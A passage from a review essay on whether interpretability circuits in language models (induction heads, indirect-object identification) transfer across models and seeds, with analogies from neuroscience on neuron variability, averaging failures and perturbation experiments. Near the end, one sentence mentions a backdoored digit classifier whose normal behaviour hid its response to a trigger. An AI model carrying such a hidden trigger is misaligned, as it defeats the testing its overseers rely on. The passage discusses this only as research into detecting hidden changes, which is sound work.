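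The shared timing now has a partial explanation. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence) in small models, and added Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads began to form after roughly this many training tokens:

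$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Model size made no significant difference. By this formula, raising the batch size from 16 to 512 delays the heads until the model has seen about nine times as many tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, but part of that correlation is automatic, because both values include the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. The formula also held when the researchers repeated six configurations with two more seeds.

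Pythia models of different sizes form induction heads at similar points in training partly because they were trained with the same batch size and context size. The training data can also determine whether the heads form at all. None formed when the training sequences were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the training passages contained naturally repeated pairs of tokens.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, also found circuits structured like transformers' induction circuits in Mamba, an architecture without the usual attention heads. But a head that recurs may not be equally important in every model. Aoyama and colleagues cite later evidence that a different set of heads handles few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Finding induction heads in a new model therefore does not fully explain its in-context learning.

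### One algorithm across the Pythia models

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues asked whether a more complicated mechanism also persists across training and model size. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints, on four tasks. They required each circuit to preserve at least 80% of the model's performance. They examined the algorithm in detail only for IOI, a task the 70-million-parameter model never learned.

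Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each of its three steps depended on the expected heads. They divided the damage from ablating those heads by the damage from ablating everything that could have affected the same step.

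The resulting shares were stable over training and generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This is evidence that the algorithm persists, but with a share of 50%, other heads could still contribute to a step in a different way. The steps transferred better than the list of heads. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

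Tigges and colleagues warned that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms, and that testing only one model family could not show whether the result depended on the architecture and training setup its models shared.

### Comparing models without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva proposed a test for whether two models share an interpretation that does not require anyone to write the interpretation down. It rests on the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if their possible implementations are, so that any network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, which they call congruity, works with samples:

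1. Make two variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task.
2. Take a variant of the first model and check whether its activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of a variant of the second model.
3. Do the same starting from a variant of the second model.
4. Repeat this $n$ times, and count the comparisons $s$, out of $2n$, in which the sibling was at least as close.

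The distance between two sets of activations is the error that remains when a linear map predicts each set from the other. The score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an interpretation, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If the sibling is always closer, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the algorithm on their six hand-written programs for checking lists of ten numbers. They compiled each program into a transformer, then trained 100 variants to respond to interventions as the program would. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer and very different widths. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that look for duplicates.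 Congruity could therefore be used to distinguish both the six programs and the two broader strategies.

Sun and Toneva then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Jack Merullo and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small and medium use the same circuit, and Tigges and colleagues had found a different one that was consistent across Pythia, so the models were expected to group by family. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, against 0.73 and 0.92 within them. A score of 0.13 means that the sibling was closer in about 93% of comparisons, if the imbalance always favored the sibling. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, were more congruent than the others, for unexplained reasons.

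The calibration doesn't fully cover this second use. The calibration's variants were separately trained networks with different architectures. For IOI, they were copies of one model in which the researchers had replaced the unimportant heads' outputs with those from a prompt with the names swapped. These copies keep the original's embeddings, MLPs and most important heads, so they may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to IOI. GPT-2 and Pythia could then get a low score simply because their activations differ on any text. Measuring congruity between the families on ordinary sentences would test this, and comparing the five retrained copies of GPT-2 small would show how much of the gap different random seeds can produce.

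### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Sun and Toneva conclude from the high scores within Pythia that researchers who want to understand how Pythia-2.8B solves IOI could study Pythia-160M instead. This would take much less work, but the argument depends on knowing something about the larger model's circuit. To make the variants, they altered the heads that earlier researchers had not identified as part of the circuit. They argue that the algorithm needs only a set of unimportant components, which fast approximate methods can find without a search for the smallest circuit. This requires less knowledge of the circuit, but researchers would still have to run the analysis on the large model and trust its result.

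The argument also relies on linear similarity. As the earlier example of adding three numbers showed, a linear map can exactly match two networks that compute in a different order. Conversely, two networks that follow the same steps but encode a value in nonlinearly related ways would look different. Sun and Toneva prove a bound that makes the dependence explicit:

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \varepsilon$$

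Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' activations, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the spreads of possible implementations ($\kappa$) for the two interpretations. For coarse interpretations, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are large, so even a perfect match between activations guarantees little. The last term, $\varepsilon$, combines several errors, one of which grows when a layer's activations are not linearly related to the output. This is likely in early layers, before the model has computed the answer.

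Even if the two Pythia models are equivalent in this sense, Pythia-160M can substitute for the larger model only in studying the three-step sequence, because it lacks the larger model's Duplicate Token Heads.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, 2026) tried to predict the components of a larger model's circuit directly from a smaller model. They scored the importance of 528 heads and MLPs in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and learned a matrix that converts those scores into scores for the 700 heads and MLPs of the 3-billion-parameter version. In the hardest test, they trained the matrix on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. They rated each predicted circuit by how well it preserved the larger model's behavior, averaged over circuit sizes.

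The predicted circuits averaged 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random matrix. Some of this performance came from the matrix alone, which they had trained by intervening on the larger model. When they scrambled the small model's scores, the result for subtraction fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so the small model's circuit was informative for that task. For indirect object identification (IOI), the result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28. Prediction was worse for larger gaps in size and much worse for Qwen2.5. They did not test prediction between model families.

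### Three models at the same scale

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, by Yongzhong Xu, compares three models of similar size. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE has 7 billion in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and sends each token through only 8 of 64 alternative blocks in a layer. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and measured how often the correct answer was still the model's top choice. The table gives the change in this rate on IOI, in percentage points.

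| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-Inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. To check whether the effects were specific to these heads, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In OLMo, ablating the random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 7 points, compared with 32 for the S-Inhibition heads. In OLMoE, it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, compared with 18 for the name movers.

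The models may still share more of the algorithm than the table suggests. Ablating Pythia's name movers alone improved its accuracy, but ablating them together with the S-Inhibition heads lowered it by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name. Pythia therefore seems to have the later steps that Tigges and colleagues described, with some redundancy. In OLMoE, ablating the S-Inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the average logit gap between the names from 3.95 to 0.95. A study that measured only the logit gap would have counted those heads as important.

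Xu repeated the comparison on three more tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. He reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared a most important group with a comparable effect. This depends on what counts as comparable, because on the city task previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE, and ablating them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

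Selecting heads by attention can also be very misleading. On the city task, ablating the five Pythia heads that seemed to look up the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. In OLMo, ablating the heads selected for continuing sequences lowered accuracy by 81 points, but ablating random heads from the same layer lowered it by an average of 58, probably because the first layer does basic processing that the rest of the model depends on.

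Xu found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on only 57% of IOI prompts. This baseline also needs checking, because other researchers measured about 99% on very similar prompts. The three larger models scored at least 99.6%, so the problem may be confined to GPT-2 small.

### Architecture, data or method?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to the attention mechanism. Pythia uses standard attention, in which every head has its own keys and values (the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies). Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. Venkatesh ablated heads in three models from each family, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of the ability being tested. On IOI, this took two to five ablations in Pythia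 and one in every Qwen model. On repeated random sequences, it took 22 in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but two to six in Qwen.

This would help interpretability, since many recent models use some form of grouped-query attention. But one ablation is a bigger intervention in Qwen than in Pythia. Venkatesh describes removing a shared set of values as disrupting every head that uses it, which is six or seven heads at once in these models. A fair comparison would remove equally large groups of heads from Pythia.

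In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for IOI was also in the first layer. Xu's random ablations show that removing first-layer heads can be very damaging whatever the task, but Venkatesh's control was a random head from a middle layer. The certified circuit sizes for Qwen2.5, which measure how many heads are enough to switch the answer, also do not suggest that one head performs the whole computation. The result may therefore reveal a bottleneck in the circuit's input more than a compact circuit.

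The method may contribute to other apparent differences too. Venkatesh's test found no measurable induction ability in Pythia-160M, although Tigges and colleagues found induction heads at work in its IOI circuit. For factual questions, he used different prompt formats for the two families. Even within one model, different prompts can lead to very different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits that both worked on each other's prompts.

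Some differences probably come from the models rather than the interpretation method. *What, Where, and How* (2026) applied one fixed method to code models and found similar results for many concepts, but code structure appeared in early layers in DeepSeek and late layers in Qwen. That difference could come from either architecture or data. The experiments on induction heads show that both can matter. Olsson and colleagues made the mechanism possible in one-layer models by changing only the architecture, and Aoyama and colleagues suppressed it by changing only the data.

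For IOI and the other composed tasks, the present evidence is not enough to separate the effects of training data and architecture. Pythia differs from Qwen2.5 and OLMo in both. OLMo and OLMoE are a better pair because they have similar data and differ mainly in whether they use experts. But with only one training run of each, their different results on IOI could also come from the random seed.

Venkatesh proposes settling his claim by training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Extending the experiment to two collections of training data, with five seeds for each combination, would take 20 runs. Researchers would then analyze every run several times with the same method. The architecture would be responsible if circuits were more concentrated with grouped-query attention for both collections, by more than the variation between seeds and repeated analyses. If the concentration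 changed with the collection instead, the training data would be responsible.

Researchers in other areas of language modeling already train models this way. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures while holding the data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width fixed. For comparing tokenizers, suitable sets of models exist at about a billion parameters. *TokSuite* (2025) describes fourteen models that share an initialization but use different tokenizers, and *TokEval* (2026) covers 46 tokenizer configurations, each with two mixtures of training data. Every model in TokSuite trains on the same number of tokens, so a model whose tokenizer packs more text into each token trains on more text. Researchers would have to account for that before attributing a difference between circuits to the tokenizer itself.

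## How neuroscience describes a population of working circuits

Researchers who retrain a model several times get several circuits for one behavior and need a way to describe them together. Neuroscientists have developed alternatives to averaging for describing a varied population of working circuits, because averages can mislead. They have often measured each conductance in many animals and given a model neuron the mean values, but the resulting neuron can behave unlike the neuron in any of those animals.

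### When the average circuit fails

Suppose a circuit works only when the product of two parameters, $a$ and $b$, is close to 1. The pairs (0.2, 5) and (5, 0.2) both work. Their mean, (2.6, 2.6), has a product of 6.76, so a circuit with these average values fails. The working pairs lie near the curve $ab = 1$, but this mean does not.

Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found this problem in a model of neurons from the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. They gave 2,000 model neurons random values for five conductances, and 164 were one-spike bursters, which fire a single impulse at the peak of each slow rise in voltage. A neuron with the mean conductances of those 164 fired three impulses per burst. The researchers built 500 more neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of those means,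 and only 28% were one-spike bursters.

Two of the conductances explain the failure. To fire a second impulse, the neuron needs enough sodium current to start it and enough potassium current to reset the voltage after the first. One-spike bursters therefore have a low sodium conductance, a low potassium conductance or both. Three examples had sodium and potassium values of (400, 20), (50, 20) and (50, 100). On a plot of the two conductances, the one-spike bursters form an L, and their mean, (283, 38), lies outside it. Researchers have to measure both conductances in the same cell to find the L, because each on its own merely tends to be low.

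Averaging sometimes works. In the same simulations, the mean of the neurons that fired two impulses per burst also fired two, and the same held for larger numbers. But the mean can mislead for another reason, which *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) illustrates with brain scans. If some people activate one brain area during a task and others activate a different one, the average scan shows activity in both areas, even though no one activated both.

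The product example applies directly to ReLU units, where only the product of a positive input weight and the output weight matters. Units with weights (0.2, 5) and (5, 0.2) compute the same function, but a unit with their average weights, (2.6, 2.6), has 6.76 times the output.

Interpretability researchers routinely average over inputs, though they rarely average the weights of separate networks to explain them. Many circuit-finding methods score every connection on each prompt and keep the connections with the highest average scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this averaging on Llama 3.1 8B with a mixture of two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 means that a circuit fully reproduces the model's behavior, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.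 A circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as well as the specialized circuits did on their own tasks. About 98% of its connections were also in at least one of the specialized circuits.

Unlike the average neuron, this average circuit works, so its good score does not show that it combines two mechanisms. To address this, the paper groups prompts with similar patterns of scores before averaging. Researchers who average over training runs would need a similar precaution, because an average over clock and pizza networks, for example, might describe neither algorithm.

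### Populations of models

Marder and Taylor (2011), in *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks*, recommend building a population of models that reproduces the variation among animals, instead of one generic model. The 2004 database of pyloric circuits is an early example. Muszkiewicz, Britton and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in cardiac electrophysiology*, describe the procedure as researchers use it for heart cells:

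1. Choose an existing model and keep its equations fixed.
2. Choose which parameters to vary and how far. A range of ±30% represents moderate variation between healthy cells, while ±100% includes cells that almost lack a channel.
3. Draw many combinations of values from these ranges.
4. Simulate each combination and keep those whose outputs fall within the range of experimental recordings.
5. Treat all the remaining models as equally valid, and use them to predict a range of responses, for example to a drug.

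The resulting population depends on the ranges and the acceptance rule, so its distribution of parameters does not show how common each value is in nature. The acceptance rule can be rather arbitrary. Sekulić, Lawrence and Skinner (2014), in *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool*, ranked models of a neuron from the hippocampus by how closely they matched recordings. They found no obvious boundary between good and bad models, so they chose a cutoff by eye and kept 150,000. To see whether the same relationships between conductances appeared in a stricter set, they also took only the 32,856 models ranked above the first one that failed to keep firing. Researchers who count attention heads could likewise report their results at several thresholds.

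The counterpart for trained networks is to train from many random seeds and report a distribution instead of a single circuit diagram. For example, He and colleagues counted the hidden units that carried the answer in each of 30 recurrent networks. Bali and colleagues made the largest such comparison of attention heads, using 1,210 training runs, and knew of no earlier comparison of heads across seeds in models of GPT-2's type. But they compared attention patterns, and no one seems to have repeated a full circuit analysis, which identifies each head's role and connections, on dozens of language models.

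Simple measurements on existing models take little compute. Trott analyzed 36 Pythia runs on a laptop, and *Start Making Sense(s)* covers nine seeds at all 154 checkpoints, or 1,386 versions of the smallest model. Training new runs takes much more. Training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one run of Pythia-160M on 300 billion tokens takes about $3\times10^{20}$ operations. A GPU that sustains $3\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 280 hours. Fifty runs would take 14,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $30,000 to $40,000 at two to three dollars an hour. The same experiment with Pythia-6.9B would cost over a million dollars.

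Researchers can find working model neurons by drawing conductances at random, but a language model with random weights will almost never work, so they have to train a population of language models instead. Training may produce only some of the networks that would work. A trained population is the right one for a claim about retrained copies, but it may be too narrow for a claim about every network with the same behavior.

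A distribution of circuits can also improve the description of a single network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a shared core in their word-copying circuits. A shared core also appeared in a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, where the connections common to most circuits recovered nearly all of the accuracy in all five models. A diagram showing how often each connection recurs would therefore be a better starting point for testing transfer than the result of one search.

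### Compensation and sensitivity

Researchers with a population of working circuits can look for relationships that hold in all of them. In the product example, $a$ and $b$ can each vary 25-fold between working circuits, but $ab$ stays near 1. A claim about the product therefore transfers to every circuit in the population, unlike a claim about the value of $a$.

Sensitivity analysis looks for such combinations by changing parameters slightly and measuring how much the output suffers. Let $x = \log a$ and $y = \log b$, and suppose the error is $E = (x+y)^2$. Starting from a working circuit, a change in $x$ alone or $y$ alone raises the error by the same amount. Testing one parameter at a time would therefore rate both as important, but would miss that they can vary together. The matrix of second derivatives contains this information:

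$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalue is 4 in the direction (1, 1) and 0 in the direction (1, −1). The error grows quickly when both parameters increase, but does not change when one doubles and the other halves. Researchers call the first kind of direction stiff and the second kind sloppy.

They can also look for compensation in the correlations between parameters. Sekulić and colleagues found three balances between conductances in their hippocampal models. Two appeared only in models with a particular current in the neuron's branches, where no one had been able to measure it. These two balances therefore suggested experiments that could establish where the current is.

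Correlations can miss compensation when many parameters share the work. Suppose that $n$ parameters must add up to a fixed total and are otherwise interchangeable. The correlation between any two of them is then

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

This correlation is −1 for two parameters, −0.5 for three and about −0.03 for 31. Yet if all but two parameters are fixed, any increase in one of those two still requires an equal decrease in the other. The lack of linear correlations that Anwar and colleagues reported for the crab's LP neuron is therefore weak evidence against compensation.

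Some invariant combinations in neural networks, such as the product of a head's query and key matrices, follow from symmetries. Others might involve whole components. The total effect of a group of heads could be similar in every training run even if each head's share varies, much as the total inhibition of the LP neuron varies less between crabs than the inhibition from either source. The five retrained copies of GPT-2 small are compatible with this, since on indirect-object identification (IOI) the scores of their best pairs of heads were closer together than those of their best single heads. But no score can exceed 100%, and that limit would bring the pairs' scores closer together even if the heads did not compensate for each other.

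A better test would measure how much each head contributes to the logit gap and check whether the total varies less than it would if the heads varied independently. Researchers would first have to match the heads by role. No one seems to have done this across language models, and the five existing copies are too few. If five training runs gave a correlation of −0.46, the figure for LP's two sources of inhibition in the crabs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.95 to 0.71. With fifty runs, it would run from about −0.65 to −0.21. Training the additional models would therefore take most of the resources needed for this test.

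### Simulation-based inference

Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020), in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, estimate the whole range of parameters that could have produced a recording. They look for the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each set of parameters $\theta$ in light of the data $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

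The prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what researchers assume before seeing the data, and the likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the parameters would produce the data. For a detailed circuit model, the likelihood is usually too hard to calculate, but running the model is easy. The method therefore relies on simulations:

1. **Choose a prior.** The pyloric model had 31 parameters, made up of eight conductances in each of three neurons and the strengths of seven synapses. Gonçalves and colleagues let each vary over a wide range.
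2. **Simulate.** They ran 18.5 million random combinations. In 174,000 of these, or just under 1%, all three neurons produced bursts. They described each of these rhythms by 18 features, such as the cycle period.
3. **Train a neural network to work backwards.** Given the features, the network outputs a probability distribution $q(\theta\mid x)$ over the parameters. Training minimizes $-\sum_j \log q(\theta_j \mid x_j)$, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the parameters that produced each simulation. With enough simulations and a flexible enough network, $q$ approaches the posterior.
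4. **Apply it to real data.** They entered the features of a recording from a crab and obtained a distribution over all 31 parameters.
5. **Check the result.** They drew parameters from this distribution, simulated them and compared the rhythms with the recording.

The 2004 search used a few preselected versions of each neuron to keep the number of combinations manageable. A grid with five values for each of the 31 parameters would require about $4.65\times10^{21}$ simulations.

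Many of the parameters could take almost any value in their range. Gonçalves and colleagues chose two very different circuits with nearly the same rhythm and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm persisted. When they left the path in the most damaging direction, the rhythm broke down within 1/27 of the path's length. The two circuits therefore belong to one connected region that is long in some directions and thin in others. Averaging the parameters of two working circuits could still produce a circuit that fails, because the midpoint between two points in a connected region can lie outside it, as it can in an L-shaped region. One path also does not show that all working circuits are connected, and Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that separate regions are hard to rule out.

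Across the population, almost all pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated. However, when the researchers drew each parameter independently from its own distribution, the circuits rarely produced the rhythm. They then fixed 29 parameters at values from a working circuit and examined which values of the other two would still work. The range was narrow, and the two were often strongly correlated. The researchers repeated this analysis for 500 working circuits in all, and many of the correlations recurred. The correlations were strongest between conductances in the same neuron. Some agreed with experiments, such as a positive correlation between two currents that increase together in living PD and LP neurons.

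This method is not feasible for the weights of a language model. It becomes difficult above about 30 parameters, and GPT-2 small has 124 million. Training 174,000 copies of Pythia-160M would also take nearly 50 million GPU-hours. A smaller version is realistic for toy networks, since researchers have already trained thousands of them to do modular addition. Researchers could train a classifier to estimate, from a network's errors, the probability that it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. This would indicate how likely an interpretation is to transfer to a new network, but only for networks trained in similar ways.

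The search for a path between solutions is easier to adapt to trained networks. Li and Shen tested the straight line between two networks by blending aligned Pythia models, but searching for a curved path would be closer to the neuroscience method. Even if all the networks along a path performed well, they might not share a mechanism, because the mechanism could change gradually along the way.

### Individual rats

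The pyloric models differ in their parameters but have largely the same mechanism. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether animals that perform a task equally well can also differ in how they compute the answer. They trained rats to listen to a rapid series of tones, each played from the left or right at a high or low pitch. In location trials, a rat had to turn toward the side with more tones. In frequency trials, it had to turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. The same sounds could therefore require opposite responses, and the rat had to discount the irrelevant feature.

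Pagan and colleagues treat the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. While a rat gathers evidence, this point moves along a nearly straight line, the choice axis, toward a left or right decision. Each tone pushes the point along the input vector $i$. If the push takes the point off the line, it drifts back, possibly to a new position on the line. The lasting movement along the line is $s\cdot i$, where the selection vector $s$ describes how the circuit's own dynamics turn a push into lasting movement.

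To solve the task, a tone's effect must be larger when its feature is relevant. The difference between the two contexts splits exactly into three parts:

$$\Delta(s\cdot i) = \bar s\cdot\Delta i_{\parallel} + \bar s\cdot\Delta i_{\perp} + \Delta s\cdot\bar i$$

A bar denotes the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ denotes the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. The symbols $\parallel$ and $\perp$ mark the parts of the input change that are parallel and perpendicular to the choice axis. A two-dimensional example, with the choice axis as the first coordinate, has one pure solution for each term:

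| What changes with context | When relevant | When irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Input along the choice axis | $i=(1,0)$, $s=(1,1)$ | $i=(0,0)$, $s=(1,1)$ |
| Input perpendicular to the axis | $i=(0,1)$, $s=(1,1)$ | $i=(0,0)$, $s=(1,1)$ |
| Selection vector | $i=(0,1)$, $s=(1,1)$ | $i=(0,1)$, $s=(1,0)$ |

In every row, a relevant tone moves the decision by 1 and an irrelevant one by 0. Real circuits can mix the three solutions, and the proportions determine each circuit's position in a triangle with a pure solution at each corner. The derivation assumes that the dynamics near the choice axis are approximately linear and that the axis points the same way in both contexts. The recordings support the second assumption, since the choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6° on average.

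Placing a rat in the triangle is harder because researchers cannot observe $s$ directly. They can measure how quickly responses in the two contexts diverge after a tone. A change in input along the choice axis separates the responses immediately, while the other two solutions separate them gradually as the activity drifts back to the line. Pagan and colleagues used recordings of 3,495 neurons in seven rats to estimate each animal's position between fast and slow. They could not tell the two slow solutions apart, so they located the rats along only one dimension of the triangle.

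The rats varied widely, and the same rat could be fast for one feature and slow for the other. Noisy measurements could also produce such a spread, but the theory predicted a link with behavior that noise would not explain. If context acts slowly, it has too little time to change the effect of a tone just before the decision, so it should matter less for late tones than for early ones. If it acts fast, it should matter equally for both. The neural and behavioral measures were correlated as predicted, at −0.73 (the minus sign comes from how the slopes are defined). The researchers calculated the two measures from tones in different halves of each trial, so chance fluctuations in the same tones could not have created the correlation. The sample was only two features in each of seven rats, but the result is good evidence that the individual differences are real.

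Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 artificial recurrent networks on the task. Most ended up near the corner of the triangle where only the selection vector changes. But the researchers could also construct networks anywhere in the triangle that performed well and resembled the animals in the usual averaged recordings, so training had produced only some of the possible solutions. An interpretation of one trained network would probably transfer to many others trained the same way, but it could be wrong for a rat or for a network built another way.

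In interpretability, the equivalent is to work out the possible solutions to a task and then locate each training run among them. Chughtai and colleagues attempted this for group operations, and Zhong and colleagues scored networks on a scale between the clock and pizza algorithms. No one seems to have done it across seeds for IOI. Researchers could begin by splitting the final logit gap into contributions from heads that raise the correct name, heads that lower the repeated name and everything else. Measuring this in the six existing GPT-2 models would take little computing time. Because the residual stream is a sum, the three contributions would add up to the whole gap if researchers held the final normalization fixed. But they would describe only the last step, so two runs with the same proportions could still detect the repeated name in different ways.

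## How perturbations expose differences that normal behavior hides

Circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions can behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a circuit's output is its excitation minus its inhibition. One circuit has an excitation of 2 and an inhibition of 1, another has 10 and 9, and both have an output of 1. Raising the excitation by 10% changes the outputs to 1.2 and 2. Each output rises by one-tenth of that circuit's excitation, so the hidden value can be calculated from the change. Raising both excitation and inhibition by 10% gives an output of 1.1 in both circuits, which reveals nothing. A perturbation can therefore expose a hidden difference only if it has unequal effects on the parts that differ.

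### Heating the pyloric circuit

Temperature is a natural perturbation for crabs, which in summer can experience temperatures from 8°C to 24°C within a day. It affects every ion channel, but some more than others. Biologists measure this sensitivity with the Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. Among ion channels, the Q10 ranges from about 1.5 to almost 100, so warming could easily upset the balance between a neuron's currents.

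In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the stomatogastric ganglia of seven crabs from 7°C to 23°C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron kept firing at the same point in the cycle.

Matching the rhythm at one temperature does not guarantee this stability. Tang and colleagues simulated 1,270 neurons that all fired in bursts at 23.5°C but had different conductances. At lower temperatures, 39.5% of them stopped bursting or failed to speed up steadily as the temperature rose. Some solutions in the 2004 database of pyloric circuits would probably fail a similar test. The simulations gave every channel's opening and closing rates the same Q10, so the 39.5% is not an estimate for real neurons.

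Above 23°C, the crabs' circuits begin to fail, and Marder reports that the disrupted activity looks different in each animal. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder looked for the source of these differences in the pacemaker (*The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, 2013). They used a drug to block most of its input from the other neurons, then heated it to 31°C. Of 14 pacemakers, three kept speeding up, four leveled off or slowed down, and seven stopped oscillating. The variation in frequency across animals did not change significantly from 11°C to 19°C, but it grew strongly at higher temperatures.

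The pacemakers also crashed in two ways. In some, the oscillation shrank gradually while its frequency stayed steady or rose. In others, it stopped abruptly at full size, and one pacemaker switched repeatedly between oscillation and silence at a constant temperature. Rinberg and colleagues reproduced both kinds of crash in a simple model, where the kind depended on the exact parameters at 11°C. Models that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly when heated. This supports the idea that the way a circuit crashes reflects its normal parameters, although the evidence for this link comes from the model, not from conductances measured in the same 14 animals.

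Crashes also occur in intact crabs. *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* reports recordings from nine animals that showed irregular periods of crashed pyloric activity as the temperature rose toward 28°C.

Measures such as the cycle period make little sense once the rhythm has broken down, so researchers need another way to describe failures in order to compare them. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds. They used software to place similar segments near each other on a map, then labeled the regions by hand. About 57% of the segments were regular. The rest included recurring types of failure, such as the LP neuron falling silent while the PD neurons continued to burst.

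Rhythms also differed between crabs under normal conditions. In 346 crabs, every measure of the rhythm varied more between animals than within one animal. Some of the differences that heat exposes may therefore correspond to small differences in normal behavior.

### Cryptic changes

A perturbation can also leave a lasting change that stays hidden until a later perturbation reveals it. Marder calls such changes cryptic. In *Repeated applications of high potassium elicit long-term changes in a motor circuit*, Rue, Alonso and Marder (2022) gave the ganglia of 14 crabs three 20-minute exposures to 2.5 times the normal concentration of potassium, each followed by 20 minutes in normal saline. During the first exposure, the PD neurons fell silent for several minutes before they recovered. During the second and third, they recovered sooner and fired more.

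Between exposures, the neurons showed no sign of this adaptation, with the same burst frequency and number of impulses per burst as before. In six more animals the adaptation persisted through three hours in normal saline, and in three others it lasted six hours. Lowering the potassium concentration for 20 minutes largely erased it. A neuron with the same normal activity could therefore respond to potassium in two ways, depending on its history.

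*How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* reports a similar effect in the sea. Crabs caught after the unusually warm winter of 2011–2012 had a normal rhythm at low temperatures, but their rhythm survived until 36–37°C, higher than the researchers had seen in previous years. In 2006 and 2016, the rhythm had disappeared by 31°C.

*Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage* (Alonso, Rue and Marder, 2023) proposes an explanation. Its model neuron monitors its own calcium currents and adjusts its conductances when its activity is off target. Many combinations of conductances produce the target activity, so after a disturbance the neuron usually ends up with a different combination. It then stops adjusting, which preserves the change.

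The model also shows why one perturbation is a poor substitute for another. Injecting current and changing the force on potassium ions both made the neuron fire continuously at first. But the neuron recovered from the injected current mainly by increasing a calcium-dependent potassium conductance, and from the potassium change by increasing its sodium conductance and a different potassium conductance.

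A language model with frozen weights does not adapt to being tested, so it has no direct equivalent of the potassium experiment. But further training can leave a cryptic change. For example, the behavior of the digit classifier with a backdoor on ordinary images gave little indication of how it would respond to the small black diamond.

### Removing parts of similar circuits

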